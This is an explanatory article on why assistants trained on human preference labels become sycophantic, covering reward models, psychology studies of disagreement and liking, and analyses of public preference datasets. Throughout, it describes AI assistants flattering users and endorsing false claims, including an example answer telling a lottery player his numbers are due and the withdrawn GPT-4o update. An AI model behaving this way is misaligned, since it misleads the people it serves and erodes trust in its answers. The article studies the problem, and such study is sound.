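# Do human raters mistake agreement for kindness when they judge AI answers?

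## Agreement, warmth and correctness in a rater's choice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from a lot of text how to continue a passage. Developers then train these models further to answer questions rather than just continue them, partly by using people's choices. A rater reads two or more answers to the same message and picks the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like it more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

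Assistants that learn from raters' choices often show what researchers call sycophancy, which means they agree with users or flatter them when they should correct, qualify or resist. The raters may be part of the cause. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that an answer is more likely to win a comparison if it matches the user's views. It is harder to establish why the rater preferred that answer. The rater may have found it kinder or truer, or may simply have enjoyed the agreement, and the record of the choice looks the same in every case.

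### How a choice reaches the assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate and to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields a preference label, a record that a rater chose one answer over the other. A ranking of four answers yields six labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

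An assistant in training produces far more answers than 40 people could read, so the developers train a second model to stand in for them. This preference model (many papers say "reward model") takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

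If answers A and B have the same score, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that a rater picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

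In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much from its starting version. If answers that agree with the user score a little higher than the alternatives, this step makes the assistant more likely to agree.

A recorded choice does not include the rater's reason. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the learned score represents whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the others on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers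 commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

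### One message, four answers

Suppose a user writes: "I've played the same lottery numbers every Saturday for ten years and never won. They must be due by now." An assistant could reply in four ways.

| | Agreeing | Disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Thank you for sharing this, and the very best of luck on Saturday! Your numbers are due: a win is more likely this week than it was at the start." | "Thank you for sharing this, and the very best of luck on Saturday! Your numbers are not due: a win is no more likely this week than it was at the start." |
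| Neutral | "You have played these numbers every Saturday for ten years without a win. Your numbers are due: a win is more likely this week than it was at the start." | "You have played these numbers every Saturday for ten years without a win. Your numbers are not due: a win is no more likely this week than it was at the start." |

Agreement means that the answer takes the same position as the rater on a claim, an opinion or a decision, whatever its tone. In the table, the second sentence of each answer shows whether it agrees. Real answers rarely make this so clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sorts responses to a user's claim into seven types, scored from 0 to 6. The types range from strong challenge to explicit validation, with clarifying questions and silence about the problem in between.

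Warm tone is friendly, caring or encouraging wording, and here it appears only in the first sentence. The warm opening thanks the user and wishes them luck, but makes no claim about their chances. The two openings are equally long because *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that length is one of the text features that correlate with people's ratings. Tone can vary even when there is nothing to agree with. In Lambert's example, someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a supportive one give the same advice, to practise and rest, in different tones.

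Acknowledging a person's feelings can look like taking their side. In *FIGS*, a test of how assistants behave over long conversations, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who insists that the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for it. An assistant can sympathise with the humiliation and still say firmly that the earth is round. They score yielding to the user and acknowledging the user's feelings on two separate scales, and criticise an earlier benchmark that counted acknowledgment towards sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) likewise states that politeness and empathy do not necessarily reflect the position an answer takes.

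Perceived warmth is how kind or friendly a rater judges an answer to be, so two raters can differ over the same words. Their judgments also depend on the instructions researchers give them. For *Artificial Impressions* (2025), annotators compared pairs of messages for warmth using four traits as a guide: good-natured, trustworthy, friendly and sincere. "Friendly" is about the wording, but raters could easily take "trustworthy" to include whether the message is right. A lottery player who is sure of his theory might well find the answer that agrees with him more trustworthy.

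Chen and colleagues give a reason to distinguish readers' impressions of an answer from its wording. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven attributes of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, then rated answers to their own prompts. People who cared more about an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of it computed from the text. Warmth was not among the seven, so the result applies to warmth only by analogy, but it shows that a text-based measure can differ greatly from what readers perceive.

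A claim is correct if it is true by an outside standard. In a lottery that draws six balls from 49, a ticket's chance of winning is 1 in 13,983,816 in the first week and the same after 520 losing weeks, because earlier draws don't affect later ones. The user is wrong and both disagreeing answers are right. If the user had instead written, "My brother says my numbers are due, but I don't think past draws make any difference", the agreeing answer would be the correct one, so agreement by itself is not a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement, and have a grader label each claim (valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and so on) before they count an agreeing answer as a failure.

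### Four explanations, four repairs

If a preference dataset contains many exchanges like the lottery one, and raters usually choose the agreeing answer, at least four explanations would fit.

The most innocent explanation for raters favoring agreement is that they like a warm tone. Warm answers agree with the user more often, so a preference for warmth can look like a preference for agreement. In an invented example, 80% of warm answers and 40% of neutral ones agree with the user, and raters who compare one of each always choose the warm one. The warm answer agrees and the neutral one disagrees in 48% of pairs; the reverse happens in 8%. The agreeing answer therefore wins 86% of the pairs in which the two answers take different positions, even though no rater considered agreement. The link between warmth and agreement is plausible because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whose work Bhattacharjee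 and colleagues cite, showed that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

In that case, developers can fix the problem by changing the answers that raters see. If the comparisons include enough warm answers that disagree with the user and enough neutral ones that agree, the preference model can learn that people wanted friendliness rather than agreement. Developers could also tell raters to look past tone. The annotators for *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy in single answers, had instructions to reward evidence-based reasoning over verbal polish or tone. This might work, but if users value a friendly manner, it discards something worth keeping.

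A rater who conflates agreement with warmth wants a kind answer and judges the agreeing one to be kinder, though its wording is no warmer. Both warm answers in the table open with the same sentence, so a rater who finds the disagreeing one colder must be reacting to its position. Psychologists have long known that an overall impression can colour ratings of particular traits, as Chen and colleagues note, citing work from 1920. Adding warm disagreeing answers would not be enough, since these raters would mark them down as cold. Asking raters for their reasons would not expose the problem either. In the PRISM data, the reasons people gave followed the qualities they perceived more closely than the measurable features of the text, and a rater who conflates the two would sincerely report that the winning answer was nicer. A remedy has to change how raters judge warmth, by defining it in terms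 of wording, training raters on pairs like those in the table, or collecting warmth scores from people who have no opinion about the lottery.

Raters may also simply enjoy being agreed with. The player may see that both warm answers are friendly, and may even suspect that the disagreeing one is right, but still enjoy hearing that the numbers are due. Better definitions would not fix this, though changing the rater might. Lambert passes on a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the two roles is difficult in a conversation of several turns, because the writer normally picks an answer and continues from it, and cannot easily wait for somebody else's verdict.

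The remaining explanation involves no bias towards agreement, at least as the rater would see it. The player believes that numbers can be due, looks for the true answer, and chooses the one that seems true. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to choose "the more helpful and honest response" and told them explicitly that "lying isn't helpful". A rater who sincerely holds a false belief can follow that instruction and still reward the false answer. The remedy is to supply the information the rater lacks, through reference material, expert raters, or automatic checks where the subject allows them. Sharma and colleagues suggest assisting the labelers and pooling the preferences of more people. Pooling removes individual mistakes but will do little about an error that most of the pool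 shares, and many people believe that a number can be due.

These explanations can all be true at once, even of a single rater, and a fix aimed at the wrong one may do harm. If raters choose the agreeing answer because they believe it, telling them to ignore tone won't stop them preferring the false answer, and it will make the assistant colder. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "paternalism trap" for answers that get the facts right but leave the person feeling dismissed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting the collected comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid and reweighting them before training, which doesn't require knowing why raters chose as they did. But someone has to decide which claims are valid, and where raters mostly preferred the answer that agreed with a false claim, reweighting can't supply the missing labels in favour of correction. Telling the explanations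 apart requires an experiment that varies tone, agreement and correctness separately.

### Whose view does the answer agree with?

So far the rater has also been the lottery player, but they are often different people, which changes what "the rater's stated view" means.

A believing rater holds the view that the answer supports or disputes. ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button after an answer to their own question are believing raters, and so are the PRISM participants, who talked with the models about their own values and about controversial topics. All four explanations can apply to both groups. The crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues are a less certain case. They wrote their own messages and chose between two replies, but they were doing paid work and could choose any topic of interest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as playing a simulated user. A worker may type "my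 numbers must be due" just to see what the model will do, and a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the worker believes it.

A third-party rater judges an answer to a view that someone else stated. Most of the prompts in the InstructGPT work came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors who labeled the answers had to infer what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues note that the labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts". The view in a prompt is therefore the customer's, and we don't know whether the labeler shares it unless someone asks. A labeler who doesn't share it gets no pleasure from seeing it confirmed, but she may still reward agreement because she guesses that the customer would like it. Her instructions could encourage this, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data and prioritized truthfulness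 and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

Raters can also choose a wrong answer through honest error when they are judging a reply to someone else. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to a user's misconception, one correcting it and one endorsing it persuasively. The workers were not the users who held the misconception, and they had no internet access or other means of checking facts. They still sometimes chose the endorsement. The pleasure of having their own stated opinion confirmed cannot easily explain that choice, but they may have been persuaded by the false answer or already shared the misconception.

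An automated judge is a model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. It may be a preference model that has learned from human labels, or a general language model that follows a written grading guide, called a rubric. The judge has stated no view of its own, so agreement can only mean agreement with what the user wrote in the prompt. The closest thing to mistaking agreement for kindness may then be in the rubric, which anyone can read. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenge the user's position. By that standard, the answer that warmly disagrees with the lottery player is unsupportive, however it opens, and fixing this means rewriting the rubric. A preference model has no such text to correct.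 If its human raters confused agreement with kindness, its scores reflect that confusion, and researchers have to test the model to find it.

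## How people judge other people who disagree with them

A preference label doesn't record the rater's reason, but psychologists can get closer to it by giving two people the same treatment, telling them different things about the opinion of the person they are dealing with, and comparing how well treated they feel. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies along these lines with 3,396 adults. Ren and Schaumberg suspected that speakers confuse being listened to with being agreed with. Their studies asked about listening rather than kindness, but this confusion would be similar to mistaking agreement for warmth.

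### An opinion revealed after the conversation

In the first study, described in *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024), students gave their views on campus life to a stranger in a video call. The stranger was an actor trained in attentive listening, who made eye contact, nodded occasionally and gave brief feedback such as "makes sense". After the call, each student read a short form that the listener had supposedly filled in. Every form indicated that the listener had understood the student and found them thoughtful, but some also indicated strong agreement with the student's views and others strong disagreement. The students then rated the listener's attentiveness on a five-point scale. They generally thought the listeners had listened well, but gave higher ratings to the ones who agreed.

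The students learned the listener's opinion only after the call was over, so it could not have affected the conversation. If the actor had said "I disagree" halfway through, the actor might have smiled less without meaning to, and the student might have become defensive or stopped explaining. A lower rating could then have been an accurate report of a worse conversation. The researchers also decided which form each student saw, so the more attentive actors were no more likely to be the ones who agreed. That leaves the revealed opinion as the explanation for the difference in ratings. An AI assistant's answer is harder to study this way because the lottery player reads the friendly opening and the verdict within seconds of each other.

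Some participants learned nothing about the listener's opinion. Schaumberg said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of her business school, that their ratings fell between those of the agreement and disagreement groups. Ratings of a listener therefore seem to rise with agreement as well as fall with disagreement.

Ren and Schaumberg found the same pattern in a simulated hiring decision, where participants recommended one of two job candidates to a trained "supervisor". Such Science's *When “You’re Not Listening!” Really Means “You Don’t Agree with Me!”*, an unsigned web summary, says this study had 388 participants, compared with 116 for the video calls. Participants rated supervisors who agreed with them higher on listening, engagement and understanding. In a further hiring study, participants also thought people who agreed with them were better at processing information.

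That last result points to Ren and Schaumberg's explanation. Speakers believe that their views are correct, so they expect anyone who takes in their reasons to agree. If the listener still disagrees, they conclude that the listener had not taken in those reasons. This explanation does not depend on whether agreement pleases the speaker.

Ren and Schaumberg tested whether people simply like those who agree with them and rate them higher on everything. They controlled statistically for other positive impressions of the listener, including likability, and disagreement still lowered listening ratings. Roughly, when speakers liked two listeners equally, they still gave the one who disagreed a lower listening score. This is good evidence about listening but less useful for warmth. Likability is closer to warmth than listening is, and the analysis adjusts for likability without measuring how much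 agreement raised it. Questionnaires also measure liking imperfectly, so the adjustment may not remove all of its influence.

The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect by giving speakers strong evidence about who had listened. In one study, participants recorded their thoughts on a sociopolitical topic and received feedback from a supposed reviewer. They rated reviewers who agreed with them but had clearly paid little attention as better listeners than reviewers who disagreed but had paid attention. This result is the most informative because the attentive reviewers really had listened better, so the participants' ranking was wrong.

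Young reports only one study in which speakers thought that listeners who disagreed with them had listened well. Those listeners expressed respect for the speaker's perspective and interest in it, and explained in general terms why they disagreed. But according to Such Science, speakers also thought that listeners who did this disagreed with them less. Ren and Schaumberg conclude that it may be "prohibitively difficult" to convey disagreement and good listening at once.

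Anyone who writes warm, disagreeing AI answers for an experiment faces the same difficulty. If raters like such an answer, they may like its warmth, or they may not have noticed that it disagrees with them. The experimenter needs a manipulation check, which measures whether a change altered what it was meant to and nothing else. Here, that means asking raters what position they think the answer takes and how warm it is.

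### Liking a stranger who agrees

In an older line of research, participants had no conversation with the person they judged. In the 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne had participants fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes and later showed them one supposedly completed by a stranger. Byrne had actually prepared the second questionnaire himself to match more or fewer of the participant's own answers. Participants liked the stranger better when more of the answers matched. They never saw or heard the supposed stranger, so a friendly manner can't explain the result. Researchers have since adapted the test to chatbots.

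Later work confirms that the effect is large. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction had a correlation of 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Actual similarity therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in attraction, which is a lot for a single factor in social psychology.

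Shared attitudes also increase attraction more when people hold them strongly. *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* pools four studies and finds a correlation of 0.44 between shared attitudes and attraction for strongly held attitudes, but only 0.22 for weakly held ones. If the same applies to AI answers, an experiment that uses weakly held opinions would underestimate the effect of agreement on people who come to the assistant with a firm belief.

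Psychologists disagree about why similarity attracts. In Byrne's reinforcement account, finding that someone shares your attitudes is rewarding, so you come to like that person. In the rival information-processing account, people treat a stranger's attitudes as information about what the stranger is like. Someone who thinks their own views are sensible will infer that a person who shares them is sensible too. Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared the two accounts across 240 laboratory studies. The size of the effect varied with the proportion of attitudes that matched, how central the attitudes were, and how salient the information was. They judged this largely consistent with the information-processing account.

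That fits well with Ren and Schaumberg's explanation, and it matters for AI raters because they may also be inferring something from agreement rather than just enjoying it. But it is not direct evidence about warmth, since people can want to work with someone, or find them attractive, without thinking them especially kind.

### How far a good manner makes up for disagreement

If people think less of those who disagree with them, some ways of disagreeing should harm their opinion less than others. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, studied language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views, and built an algorithm that scores texts for it. Government executives who scored higher in discussions of contentious policies were seen as better teammates, advisors and workplace representatives. So were executives whose partners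 rated them as more receptive, but executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict how they were seen. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

Those two results could mislead, because more agreeable people might write more receptively and also get on better with others for different reasons. Yeomans and colleagues therefore turned the algorithm's findings into a "receptiveness recipe" for writers to follow. Readers saw writers who used it as more desirable future collaborators and found their messages more persuasive. This is better evidence that receptive writing itself improves how people judge someone who disagrees with them. But the comparison was between ways of engaging with an opposing view, so it doesn't show whether people judge a receptive opponent as favorably as someone who agrees with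 them.

Being receptive is also different from being polite. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive use the wrong cues, becoming polite and formal instead of engaging. The warm answers to the lottery player have the same weakness, since they don't address his reasoning. A better answer that disagrees might explain why ten losing years make a win feel close, and he might find it much kinder.

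*Listening Across the Divide* (Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much a listener's manner can offset disagreement. It defines high-quality listening as attention, comprehension and positive intention towards the speaker. One of its scales, relatedness, includes items such as "I felt cared about" and is about as close to a measure of perceived warmth as this literature has. In one of the paper's five studies, 187 students each chose a job candidate and then discussed the choice over Zoom with a research assistant who always disagreed. In some conversations, the assistant reflected the student's reasoning, asked open questions and paraphrased the answers. In others, the same assistants listened only moderately well, making regular eye contact but sometimes glancing at a phone and asking no follow-up questions. Relatedness averaged 7.32 on a nine-point scale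 with high-quality listening and 5.38 with moderate listening.

Another study, by Saluk and colleagues, also varied agreement. They randomly assigned 492 people to recall one of four kinds of conversation with a colleague. Average relatedness for each kind was as follows.

| | Colleague agreed | Colleague disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-quality listening | 6.71 | 5.43 |
| Moderate-quality listening | 4.22 | 3.03 |

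Good listening raised scores by 2.44 points on average, and agreement raised them by 1.24. The two effects were additive, with no sign that agreement mattered less when the listening was good. So people felt more cared about by a colleague who listened well and disagreed than by one who listened moderately and agreed. They felt most cared about by one who listened well and agreed.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of agreement alone. Participants chose real conversations from memory, and the disagreements they remembered may have been colder, longer or about more serious matters. The opinions also came out before or during the conversation rather than afterwards, a distinction Ren and Schaumberg make, so they may have changed the whole exchange.

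Saluk and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a live study in which 205 students discussed student employment over Zoom with a research assistant. The study compared three conditions: high-quality listening with disagreement, moderate listening with disagreement, and moderate listening with agreement. The two moderate conditions differed only in whether the assistant briefly agreed or disagreed. This time agreement made no statistically significant difference to perceived listening (p = 0.53) or relatedness (p = 0.23). Relatedness was 1.39 points higher with high-quality listening and disagreement than with moderate listening and agreement.

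The live result fits poorly with Ren and Schaumberg's, but it does not prove that agreement has no effect. Agreement raised average relatedness by 0.40 points (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 1.06), so a moderate benefit is still possible, though one as large as the 1.24 points from recalled conversations looks unlikely. The assistants expressed their opinion only briefly, whereas Ren and Schaumberg's forms conveyed strong agreement or disagreement. The students may also have cared less about an employment policy than other people care about police reform or vaccine mandates, two of the topics in Ren and Schaumberg's studies. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

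The study also lacked a condition with both high-quality listening and agreement, so it can't show whether speakers respond as well to disagreement as to agreement when the listening is good. In the high-quality condition, the assistants reflected the speaker's view before they disagreed, which speakers may have taken for partial agreement. Saluk and colleagues checked that the disagreement seemed equally typical in both disagreeing conditions, but a typical disagreement can still seem milder than it is.

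Other evidence suggests that an engaged manner changes how much disagreement people perceive. *Listening to understand*, an earlier set of four experiments, starts from the hypothesis that high-quality listening makes speakers feel closer in attitude to a listener who disagrees. The news site Silicon Canals gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which a teacher affirmed either the reader's argument or the reader's intentions before arguing the other side. Affirming the argument raised perceived similarity by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control, and affirming the intentions raised it by 0.33. This effect is useful for calming a dispute, but it makes the effects of tone and agreement harder to measure separately.

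It is also unclear how much of this applies to an AI assistant's written answers, which contain only words. Saluk and colleagues' listeners could use their eyes and voices, and *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* raises the possibility that people convey receptiveness through how they sound as well as what they say.

### Is agreement part of kindness?

Agreeing with people is an ordinary way of being nice to them, so someone who rates an agreeing person as warmer may not be making a mistake. This is a serious objection to all of the above, which assumes that agreement and kindness are different things.

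Linguists have long treated agreement as part of politeness. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) found strong parallels in how speakers of different languages construct polite speech, and they counted friendliness as a form of politeness. Their theory rests on "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others to find one's own wants desirable, and the eLanguages teaching page *social interaction and face* takes it to include wanting to be liked and agreeing with others. *Politeness* lists "Seek agreement" and "Avoid disagreement" among the strategies for attending to positive face. On this account, a rater who finds an agreeing answer warmer would be reading a social signal correctly.

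Agreement can also be evidence of goodwill, even when it isn't kind in itself. Suppose that half of the people you talk to wish you well, and that well-wishers agree with you 60% of the time while everyone else agrees 40% of the time. If you know nothing else about someone, you should put the chance that they wish you well at 60% if they agree with you and 40% if they disagree. Participants in an experiment don't know that a researcher decided who would agree with them. They treat agreement as a sign of goodwill, which may work well enough in the rest of their lives, so it seems harsh to call that an error.

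Brown and Levinson list 15 strategies for positive politeness, and many of them leave a speaker free to disagree, such as attending to the other person's interests, joking, or offering sympathy and understanding. Under "Avoid disagreement" they also include token agreement, pseudo-agreement and white lies. So agreement can be both polite and insincere, and a lottery player who is told a white lie about his numbers may spend more on tickets because of it. What counts as polite also varies by culture. Saluk and colleagues caution that most of their participants came from Western cultures where direct speech is the norm, and that their results may not fully apply where people value indirectness.

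The argument from evidence also has a limit, because agreement should matter less when there are better clues. With the same invented figures, if the other person's manner has already made you 95% sure that they wish you well, agreement should raise your estimate only to about 97%, and disagreement should lower it only to about 93%, assuming manner and opinion are separate clues. The gap between an agreeing and a disagreeing person shrinks from 20 percentage points to about four. A rater who still sees a wide gap between two plainly friendly answers is giving agreement too much weight. Ren and Schaumberg's participants seem to have done something similar when they judged listening, giving a reviewer's opinion more weight than clear signs of whether the reviewer had paid attention.

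An AI assistant's agreement may be an even poorer clue. If the assistant agrees with nearly everyone, its agreement is almost no evidence of how it would treat any particular person.

To show that raters are mistaken about warmth, researchers would need a question with a right answer, as Ren and Schaumberg had for attention. They could ask raters to judge only the friendliness of the wording, and see whether they rate the same opening sentence lower when a disagreement follows it. They could also tell raters that a coin toss decided the answer's position. Agreement would then be no evidence of goodwill, and a rater who still inferred more goodwill from the agreeing answer would be making an error.

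Without such a test, a rater who says they felt better treated by the person who agreed with them may be describing their feelings accurately.

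## What existing preference data show

Several large collections of preference labels are public, so researchers can check whether raters prefer agreement in the kind of choices that assistants learn from. These choices concern AI answers, unlike most of the evidence from conversations between people. But the people who collected the labels did not vary tone and agreement separately, so analysts have to use statistics to separate their effects.

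### A regression on Anthropic's data

The usual source for the claim that raters reward agreement is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of choices made by Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random from the part of the dataset about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 24 qualities, such as which was more friendly. GPT-4 could also reply that the two were similar. Two of the qualities covered agreement, one with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated and the other with those the user had only implied.

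They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts each choice from these comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₄φ₂₄)))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a particular quality, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are similar. The matching α is the weight of that quality in the raters' choices, which the regression estimates from the data. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference between the two scores written as a sum of contributions from the 24 qualities. The regression was Bayesian, so it started with a prior assumption about the weights and updated it using the data. The prior was a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and scale 0.01, which made each quality equally likely to help or hurt an answer and pulled weak effects towards zero.

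The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in 1,000 pairs set aside for testing. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. So the 24 comparisons predict raters' choices almost as well as a large model that reads the full text.

Answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win when the other qualities were equal, and so were truthful answers. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive qualities, although authoritativeness was more predictive in some checks. Each quality had a small effect, changing an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, so agreement could raise it from 50% to about 56%. The formula adds these effects in log-odds, where a 56% chance is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Two effects of that size would give an answer a 62% chance of winning, and four would give it 72%.

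GPT-4 had also compared the answers on friendliness, empathy and politeness, so the estimate for agreement applies to answers that GPT-4 found equal on all three. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement still had an effect. This is evidence against the most innocent of the four explanations, that raters like a warm tone and warm answers happen to agree more often. If raters only ever chose the warmer answer, a regression with perfect labels would show no separate effect of agreement.

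The other three explanations remain possible, because raters would produce this result if they mistook agreement for kindness, enjoyed agreement, or honestly believed the user's claim. The comparison on truthfulness does not rule out honest belief, because it uses GPT-4's assessment of what was true, not the rater's.

### Problems with the labels

The agreement questions cover fit with a user's stated preferences as well as agreement with a claim or an opinion. If a user says she is vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a lentil stew "agrees better" with her preferences than a beef stew does. Raters who choose the lentil stew are rewarding the assistant for taking her diet into account. The regression can't show how much of the effect comes from cases like this.

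GPT-4's judgments of tone may also be too rough to remove the influence of warmth. Consider the pairs in which the two answers take different positions and GPT-4 rates them equally friendly. Suppose that GPT-4 has missed a real difference in tone in one pair out of six, and that raters ignore agreement and always choose the warmer answer when the tone differs. If 80% of warm answers and 40% of neutral ones agree with the user, as in the earlier example, the agreeing answer would win 86% of the mislabelled pairs and half of the others, or 56% overall. Warmth alone could therefore produce an effect as large as any in the regression. This many errors may be unlikely, though, because GPT-4 would have to miss the difference on all three questions about manner.

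Sharma and colleagues checked some labels by hand, thought that GPT-4 did the task well, and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. They argue that occasional errors matter little in such a large dataset. More data does reduce random noise in the estimates, but it would not fix the problem above, because the same proportion of pairs would still have the wrong label. There could also be an error in the other direction. If GPT-4 tends to call agreeing answers friendlier, the regression will attribute some of the effect of agreement to friendliness and understate how much agreement matters.

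A regression also has trouble separating qualities that usually occur together. The estimated effects of the two agreement questions had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect. The general pattern held when they repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and when they removed qualities from the regression to imitate an unmeasured confounder. These checks are reassuring about confounders that resemble the 24 qualities, but less so about others. For instance, none of the questions covered whether an answer refused the request, and raters may mark down a disagreeing answer because it also refuses to help.

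### Whether the user was right

The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases in October 2026, using three datasets with different kinds of raters. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Chatbot Arena is an open website where real users vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study how people's values differ, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 exchanges from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left about 41,800.

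A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers in two phases. It first judged the user's claims. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, and "Remote work is more productive" is contested. Claims based on faith or values have their own label, as do personal reports such as "My boss yelled at me today", so the grader doesn't have to call them true or false. It then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on agreeability, meaning how far the answer sided with the user. Fixed rules combine the two judgments and flag an answer that fails to challenge a claim when it should.

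In a test on 299 answers, the grader's flags for inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three human annotators 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that the majority did not, so it flags somewhat too often.

The next table shows how often the answer raters preferred was more agreeable than the one they rejected, and how often it was less agreeable. The gap is the first column minus the third. Each four-way choice in Community Alignment counts as three pairs.

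| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The overall preference for agreement, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as weak, looks weaker than it is because in many pairs both answers agree with the user equally. A rater's choice between two such answers can't show a preference for agreement, and a preference model can't learn one from it. When these pairs are excluded, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

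The gaps also varied with the validity and subject of the claim. These are four of the categories that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
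| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for validation is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the gap nearly disappears for invalid moral claims (−2.3 points), but it fits Chatbot Arena poorly, where invalid moral claims have the largest gap in their tables (23.4 points). These figures may be imprecise, because a category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to be included. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the 95% margin of error would be about ±13 points. The 23.4-point gap would probably still differ from zero, but the −2.3-point gap could easily be zero.

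In pairs where the grader flagged only one answer for agreeing when it should not have, the flagged answer won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. So raters in the first two datasets slightly favoured bad agreement, and those in the third showed no preference. Chatbot Arena voters reacted much more strongly to the opposite mistake. When only one answer wrongly challenged the user, it lost 74% of the time. Training an assistant on such votes would discourage it from challenging anyone unless it is very sure.

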